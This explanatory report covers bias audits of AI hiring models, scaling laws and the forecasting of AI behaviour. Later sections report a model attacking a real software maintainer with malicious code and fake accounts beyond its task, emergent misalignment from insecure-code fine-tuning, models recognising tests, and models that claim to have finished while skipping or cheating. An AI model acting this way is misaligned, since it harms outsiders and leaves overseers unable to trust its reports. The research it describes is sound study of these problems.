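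Names caused only part of this gap. The female versions also used stereotypically feminine words such as "empathetic" where the male versions used words such as "decisive". When Keita and colleagues varied the names and the wording separately on 300 résumés, the masculine wording raised the estimate in every model and role they tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half of the cases, and in those they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

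A model can favour women for interviews and men for pay without being inconsistent, because the tasks differ. A salary estimate may partly be a forecast of what employers pay, and a model trained on existing salaries could accurately reproduce the gap between men's and women's pay. Its estimates would then have little statistical bias, but an employer who used them to set wages would continue the social bias in the data.

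### Dialect instead of names

Results disagree most clearly in direction when researchers signal race through dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message spoken in two ways. The researchers gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race in the prompts. Some tweets were translations of each other, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

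The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they selected conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they selected a death sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. Real courts do not decide cases this way, so these figures measure an association and do not predict verdicts.

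When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but its strongest associations with speakers of the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Among the models available in several sizes, the larger ones showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's open associations more positive than GPT-3's but had no clear effect on the covert ones.

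Those models are now old, but the effect has persisted in later ones. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using both names and dialect. The name and dialect tests used different texts, but in both the model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the writer was hireable.

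| Sign of group membership | Average change in "hireable" answers | Models with a change in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctively black name instead of white | +3.1 points | 19 of 19 |
| African American English instead of standard English | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |

The penalty for dialect was about ten times as large as the bonus for names. The estimate comes from only 15 pairs of introductory texts, though the penalty was statistically significant in 14 of the 19 models. Törnberg compared only two dialects, so some of the penalty could be for informal writing in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested that explanation on the earlier models and found that it could not account for the stereotypes.

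Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors look for most often. Prejudice about grammar is harder to recognise than a model rating "Emily" above "Lakisha" on the same résumé. The name experiment supports this, because the models favoured minority names only in hiring. On other questions, they usually rated people with black names as less warm and less self-disciplined than people with white names.

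Dialect bias can also depend on whether a model rates texts separately or together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate pairs of equivalent tweets in different dialects from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 all favoured standard English when they rated each tweet alone, and the gaps in ratings mostly grew when they saw both together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap relative to the spread of the gaps rose by about 52 per cent. Some other versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently.

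The side-by-side result matters to employers because shortlisting means comparing candidates. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others, and it worked less reliably in side-by-side comparisons. *Can AI Judge You?* notes another problem with such comparisons. In a recent audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, ties and preferences for one position in the list were as large as the demographic effects. Auditors therefore have to present each pair in both orders.

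### Bias that appears under realistic conditions

A model can pass a simple audit and fail a more realistic one, even when names are the only sign of a candidate's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated earlier tests in which a model screened candidates under an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction kept racial gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates when given Meta's details, despite the instruction.

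The gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, but it came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference.

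The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its explanations were all plausible, and none mentioned race or gender. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition similarly left out the method it used.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' activations. They ran an open model on invented cases that differed in race, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. This difference gives a direction along which the model represents race. If, for example, candidates with black names average 6 along this direction and candidates with white names average 2, the edit sets the value to 4 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They did the same for gender and applied both edits in every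 layer.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when a résumé had no revealing name but mentioned an alumni group of a historically black college, although the invented cases had signalled race differently. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who rents a commercial model would have to rely on the developer to apply it. It also corrects only for the groups someone has thought of. Removing information about a group does not guarantee equal results, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a rule with no access to group membership can still be biased between groups.

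Human review may not catch the bias that remains. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white candidates equally often when the advice was neutral or absent. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time.

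### Preference for AI-written text

A language model may also favour people who use language models. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, borrowed the design of discrimination experiments. They had models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option that a language model had described.

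The models' preference for model-written descriptions would not be a bias if those descriptions were simply better, so Laurito and colleagues gave a small group of people similar choices. The people preferred the model-written versions less strongly than the models did. The result suggests that an applicant who writes a cover letter without AI could lose to an equally qualified one who used it, but the experiment did not involve job applications. It also used models from several generations ago, and later ones may choose differently.

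### Reading a rule and testing a network

People can argue about an explicit optimiser's objective before the program makes any decisions. Eastgate's residents, for example, could ask the delivery company to add a penalty for late parcels. A trained network has no written objective to amend. Developers can add an instruction, but Karvonen and Marks found that the same instruction worked in one prompt and failed in another, so someone has to test each use.

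In practice, an explicit rule may be no easier to inspect. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which includes education and whether a defendant has a job, but kept the specific calculations secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct the formula from public data and found that it probably differs from what ProPublica assumed. The analysis also suggests that many scores may be wrong because of calculation errors.

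Publishing the formula would not be enough either, because a rule can take its bias from its inputs. A score that adds a point for each previous arrest looks neutral, but it gives more points to people from heavily policed districts for the same conduct. People can discover this only by examining how the police made the arrests, much as they would have to examine a network's training data.

Networks are also easier to test for bias than human judges, who remember a case and may notice that someone is testing them. An auditor can give a network the same résumé a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. Törnberg collected more than 4 million judgements from 19 models, while researchers sent about 83,000 applications in the large experiment on US employers. A company can repeat an audit whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

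Such audits find only the differences they test for. An audit that changed only names and asked only about hiring would have found no prejudice against black applicants in Törnberg's models, or would have found a bias in favour of them. Published audits also mostly test general-purpose models with prompts that researchers wrote, while employers buy complete screening products. Gao and colleagues report that most of the largest US companies use Workday's screening software, and that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against black, female and older applicants. Tests of GPT-5.4 mini cannot settle such claims. An auditor would need to run matched applications through the product itself, with the employer's own job descriptions and settings.

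## How well the behaviour of AI systems has been forecast

An audit describes a system as it was when it was tested, but people who rely on the system also want to know how it will handle untested inputs and how the next version will differ. Developers can forecast the average error of a planned language model very accurately. They find it harder to forecast which tasks the model will be able to do, and harder still what it will do when a task leaves it room to choose.

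### Scaling laws for average error

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's average error from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the average next-word penalty, N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training text. The 1.69 is the penalty that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The formula gives these values:

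| Weights | Pieces of training text | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the right next piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |

Each row takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one above, and the improvement shrinks from 0.45 to 0.22. A developer who has trained many small models can therefore estimate how well a huge one will perform before paying to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final penalty very closely from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

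The constants apply to one way of training on one body of text, and a later re-analysis of the same experiments revised them. A more serious limitation is that L averages over every kind of text, so a fall from 2.13 to 1.91 doesn't show whether the larger model has learned chemistry or long division. It also doesn't predict the effects of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

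In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. GPT-3's score on simple arithmetic, for example, stayed near zero until the model had 13 billion weights, then rose sharply. The researchers called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

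Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often produces the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right 0.1 per cent of the time. This rises to 11 per cent if it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, and to 60 per cent if it does so 95 per cent of the time, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap in the score. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero, and its progress up to that point would not show.

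In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the right option had the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored some of the same outputs with measures that gave partial credit, the jumps in performance mostly became smooth curves.

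This explains many of the surprises, but the leap in usefulness is still real, because someone who needs a ten-digit number needs all ten digits. A developer who had tracked accuracy per digit could have predicted the leap. Prediction is harder with multiple-choice questions, because a model's probability for the right option may rise from 0.2 to 0.4 while its probability for one wrong option rises to 0.5, and the model still gets no credit. The developer also has to know which skill to track. Nanda and colleagues could measure the hidden progress of their clock-arithmetic networks only after working out the method the networks used.

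Forecasting GPT-4's performance from smaller models worked on one task and failed on another. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. In the other task, called hindsight neglect, models had to judge whether a bet that happened to turn out badly had been worth taking. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

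### Predicting success on a single question

A benchmark score averages a model's results over many questions, so it is little help in predicting how the model will do on a particular one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, describes questions and models on the same scales. It uses 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of other minds. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric, as *Scales++* (2025) explains. A model's results on the rated questions then show what level of each demand it can handle.

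In a simplified version with one scale, if a model answers most questions correctly at level 2 of quantitative reasoning, half at level 3 and few at level 4, the forecaster predicts that it will correctly answer a new question rated 2, even in a subject it has never been tested on. The real predictor combines the ratings on all the scales, plus one for how easy the answer is to guess.

Zhou and colleagues tested the rating method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions well, including questions from tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. It did better than predictors trained directly on the wording of the questions, especially on unfamiliar material. Unlike a benchmark average, the ratings also show why a model is likely to fail.

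These forecasts concern whether an answer will be right. They are little help in predicting what a model will do when it cannot find the answer, which may matter more for an agent with access to email or a company's files. For example, a demand profile might correctly predict that an agent will fail to fix a program, but not whether it will report or conceal the failure.

### Failures too rare to see in testing

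Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate is unacceptable, and ordinary testing can't show that a rate is very low. If a system's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A developer who sees no failures in that many tests can therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

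In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, which gives more information per test than recording only whether it did. Most requests have a tiny probability, but a few have a much higher one and account for most of the risk. As a model receives more requests, the highest probability among them is likely to rise.

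The method predicts how much worse. It takes minus the logarithm of the highest probability and assumes that this number shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests. In this invented example, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the other two:

| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Minus its base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
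| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

The factor is 1.5, because 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 and 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67. Sending each of the first 1,000 requests once would very probably have produced no harmful answer, yet the forecast is that one of 100,000 requests will produce one about once in 60 attempts. The actual method fits a straight line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a line.

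Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. Another model generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling would take too long, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the network's output. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value.

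Across a wider range of test sizes, some with only 100 requests, 72 per cent of forecasts of the worst request were accurate to within one power of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than forecasts that are too high, and these were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

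A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is imprecise by most engineering standards, but it can still distinguish a risk that needs attention from one that doesn't. Its main weakness is that it assumes requests in real use resemble those in the test. The simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, as KataGo's opponent did. Extrapolating from ordinary games would not have predicted how often that opponent won.

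### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 a side effect of fine-tuning surprised researchers. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with undisclosed security flaws. On subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised dictators. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

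*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The second comparison shows that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect, because the assistant wrote the same kind of code but had an innocent reason to do so.

Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. They rated surprise rather than probability, so the survey doesn't measure exactly how wrong they were. But hindsight could not bias their ratings, since they did not know which results were real.

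Later studies have made the effect somewhat more predictable, although their results differ on where it occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and it tended to be more severe in larger models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four of its models, which had only 6.9 billion weights each, after fine-tuning on each of three kinds of harmful advice. The four models' initial training data had differed in what it said about AI, and those that behaved better before fine-tuning were no more resistant to the effect.

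The studies' results probably differ partly because they measure different things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a reported rate depends on the data, the model and the training set-up. It also argues that a proper measurement should exclude answers that only repeat the training subject and answers that are bad because the model has become less capable. Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model, with its five incompatible identities, shows why the second exclusion matters.

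There is more agreement that developers can often anticipate the effect during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of their performance on the task. Customers who fine-tune a commercial model through a company's service often cannot inspect it during training, but smaller training steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

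Researchers can also make some predictions before training starts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on a set of test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecaster that does not use the model itself. Given a description of a model, a set of training data and a type of failure, it estimates the probability that training will significantly increase that failure. It did well above chance on a benchmark covering 17 models, 32 sets of data and 16 types of failure.

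That is real progress in under two years, but someone must think of a failure before the forecaster can predict whether it will occur. The 16 failures come from earlier research, so the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can foresee a new one, which the surveyed researchers failed to do. The benchmark also identifies failures from the fine-tuned models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which can be a poor guide to how the models behave.

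### When a model's judgement did not predict its conduct

The clearest example of such a mismatch was discovered by accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and their developers' usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI reported in its *Incident Report*, published that August, that in 10 of 122 runs a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of the 43 runs that used its model Claude Mythos 5.

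In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI, which tests models professionally, had not expected this conduct, so it had in effect made a wrong forecast. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme measures. AISI also said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction to avoid such conduct.

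Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the worst run with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the real internet. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue the task in some runs, and in others stopped it and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

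After about four added facts about harm, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But the facts made no difference when it carried on with the task, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, models also obeyed once the instructions made the priority clear, though they did so every time.

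All the models in the replay except Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data could. But AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be harmful, not whether it would carry one out. Inferring its conduct from its answer requires assuming that it acts on such judgements, which it did not do in these runs.

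The models' mistakes in reasoning were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Random confusion would have produced errors in both directions. Mythos 5, for instance, inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call the pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, but they had no access to the training and could not test the idea.

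To test whether the incident was unusual, they put eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
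| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, but they call for different forecasts. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where doing so was easier. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack was out of bounds. However, the newer Claude models' rates are hard to interpret because these models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it wrote that the responses it was receiving were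 fabricated.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell. If training made the difference, the low rates of bad behaviour should carry over to real use; otherwise, they describe only situations that look like tests.

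### A patchwork of motivations

Forecasters have more evidence about less dramatic misbehaviour in everyday work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes months of giving long, difficult tasks to models, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early and said they had finished, left out the trickiest parts, or cheated without making it clear. When the writer asked a model directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Mythos 5 was also more accurate when asked directly than in the work itself.

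Redwood Research interprets this as a general tendency to seek apparent success, but doubts that a single objective lies behind it. It attributes much, perhaps most, of the behaviour to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training. On this account, a model skips awkward parts of a task because graders rarely noticed, and writes long lists of achievements because graders liked them. These habits work together without a unifying plan, much as the partial rules in arithmetic combine to produce a correct answer.

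The essay acknowledges that many people, particularly employees of AI companies, think current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. It also concedes that the tasks were unusually hard, and hard to check, so people who use a model for ordinary programming and watch it closely would see fewer problems. Both accounts may be accurate for different kinds of work. Järviniemi and colleagues offer a more unified explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour, a drive to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to establish. Redwood Research also warns that apparent-success-seeking could broaden in later models into a longer-term pursuit of reward, which would be closer to the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described.

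These accounts lead to different forecasts. A model with a patchwork of habits should cheat on tasks like those where cheating was rewarded in training, and may not cheat on other tasks even when it would be easy. A model that pursued apparent success as a single goal would cheat wherever cheating looked likely to work, including in situations unlike any in training. A tester could test which account fits better by inventing new ways to cheat that training can't have rewarded and seeing whether the model uses them.

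The essay also gives a probability of about 70 per cent that the problems it describes will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, and about 45 per cent that they will be almost completely gone. It describes similar problems as very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the results.

### How long a description stays true

Even an accurate description of a model's weaknesses may not apply to its successors. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up, fitted a trend across the models' release dates, and compared the effect at the end of September 2026 with the published one. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

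| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

In one of the original studies, from 2023, 55 per cent of the references ChatGPT supplied for literature reviews were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any. Most of the other findings that no longer held were also failures of ability, such as miscounting the letters in a word or overlooking facts in the middle of a long document. Those that persisted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. Social biases had weakened but not disappeared. A preference for AI-written abstracts, like the one Laurito and colleagues reported, had reversed in the fitted trend.

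Models used to flatter users by abandoning correct answers when challenged. They no longer do, but their tendency to praise whatever the user already prefers has grown stronger since researchers first described it. The other two effects that grew were AI judges' preference for their own output and models' habit of choosing some numbers too often when asked for random ones. Greater ability does not remove a tendency that training rewards. A model needs better knowledge to defend a correct answer, but it can praise a user's favourite poem at any level of ability, and users may rate it more highly for doing so.

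Companies can also change such tendencies deliberately. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did. This result is compatible with Queen and Zou's, because it compares two products from one company, whereas they fitted a trend across eight developers. A forecaster who applied the general trend to ChatGPT-5 could still have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

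The findings that expired lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's report for the Russian magazine TechInsider (2026). One of them, that models reason for too long about simple sums, lasted only six weeks. A stereotyped description of black women as resilient persisted for more than three years.

The 16-month average covers only the findings that expired, so it is not the expected life of a finding. Suppose that four of ten findings expire after 10, 14, 18 and 22 months, and the other six still hold after two years. The average life of the four is 16 months, but 60 per cent of the findings have lasted longer than two years. Gubailovsky reports a similar share for the real sample, with about 60 per cent of the weaknesses still visible two years after publication. Many of those had weakened, however. Queen and Zou say that within 15 months most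 of the findings they tested had either expired or become substantially weaker.

The sample may not represent findings in general. Widely cited weaknesses tend to be striking, and striking effects often look smaller when researchers measure them again. Developers can also train their models to avoid a mistake once it is well known, so a widely cited weakness may disappear sooner than an obscure one that nobody tries to fix.

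Academic publishing is slow by comparison. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. The only AI it tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a similar problem with a study of AI therapy that used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

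A description of a model's behaviour can also go out of date while the product's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same commercial access point twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had reversed. A customer who audited it carefully the first time would have had no reason to expect a change unless the company announced one. Repeating a small, fixed set of tests at regular intervals would catch many such changes, if the tests cover the behaviour that changed.
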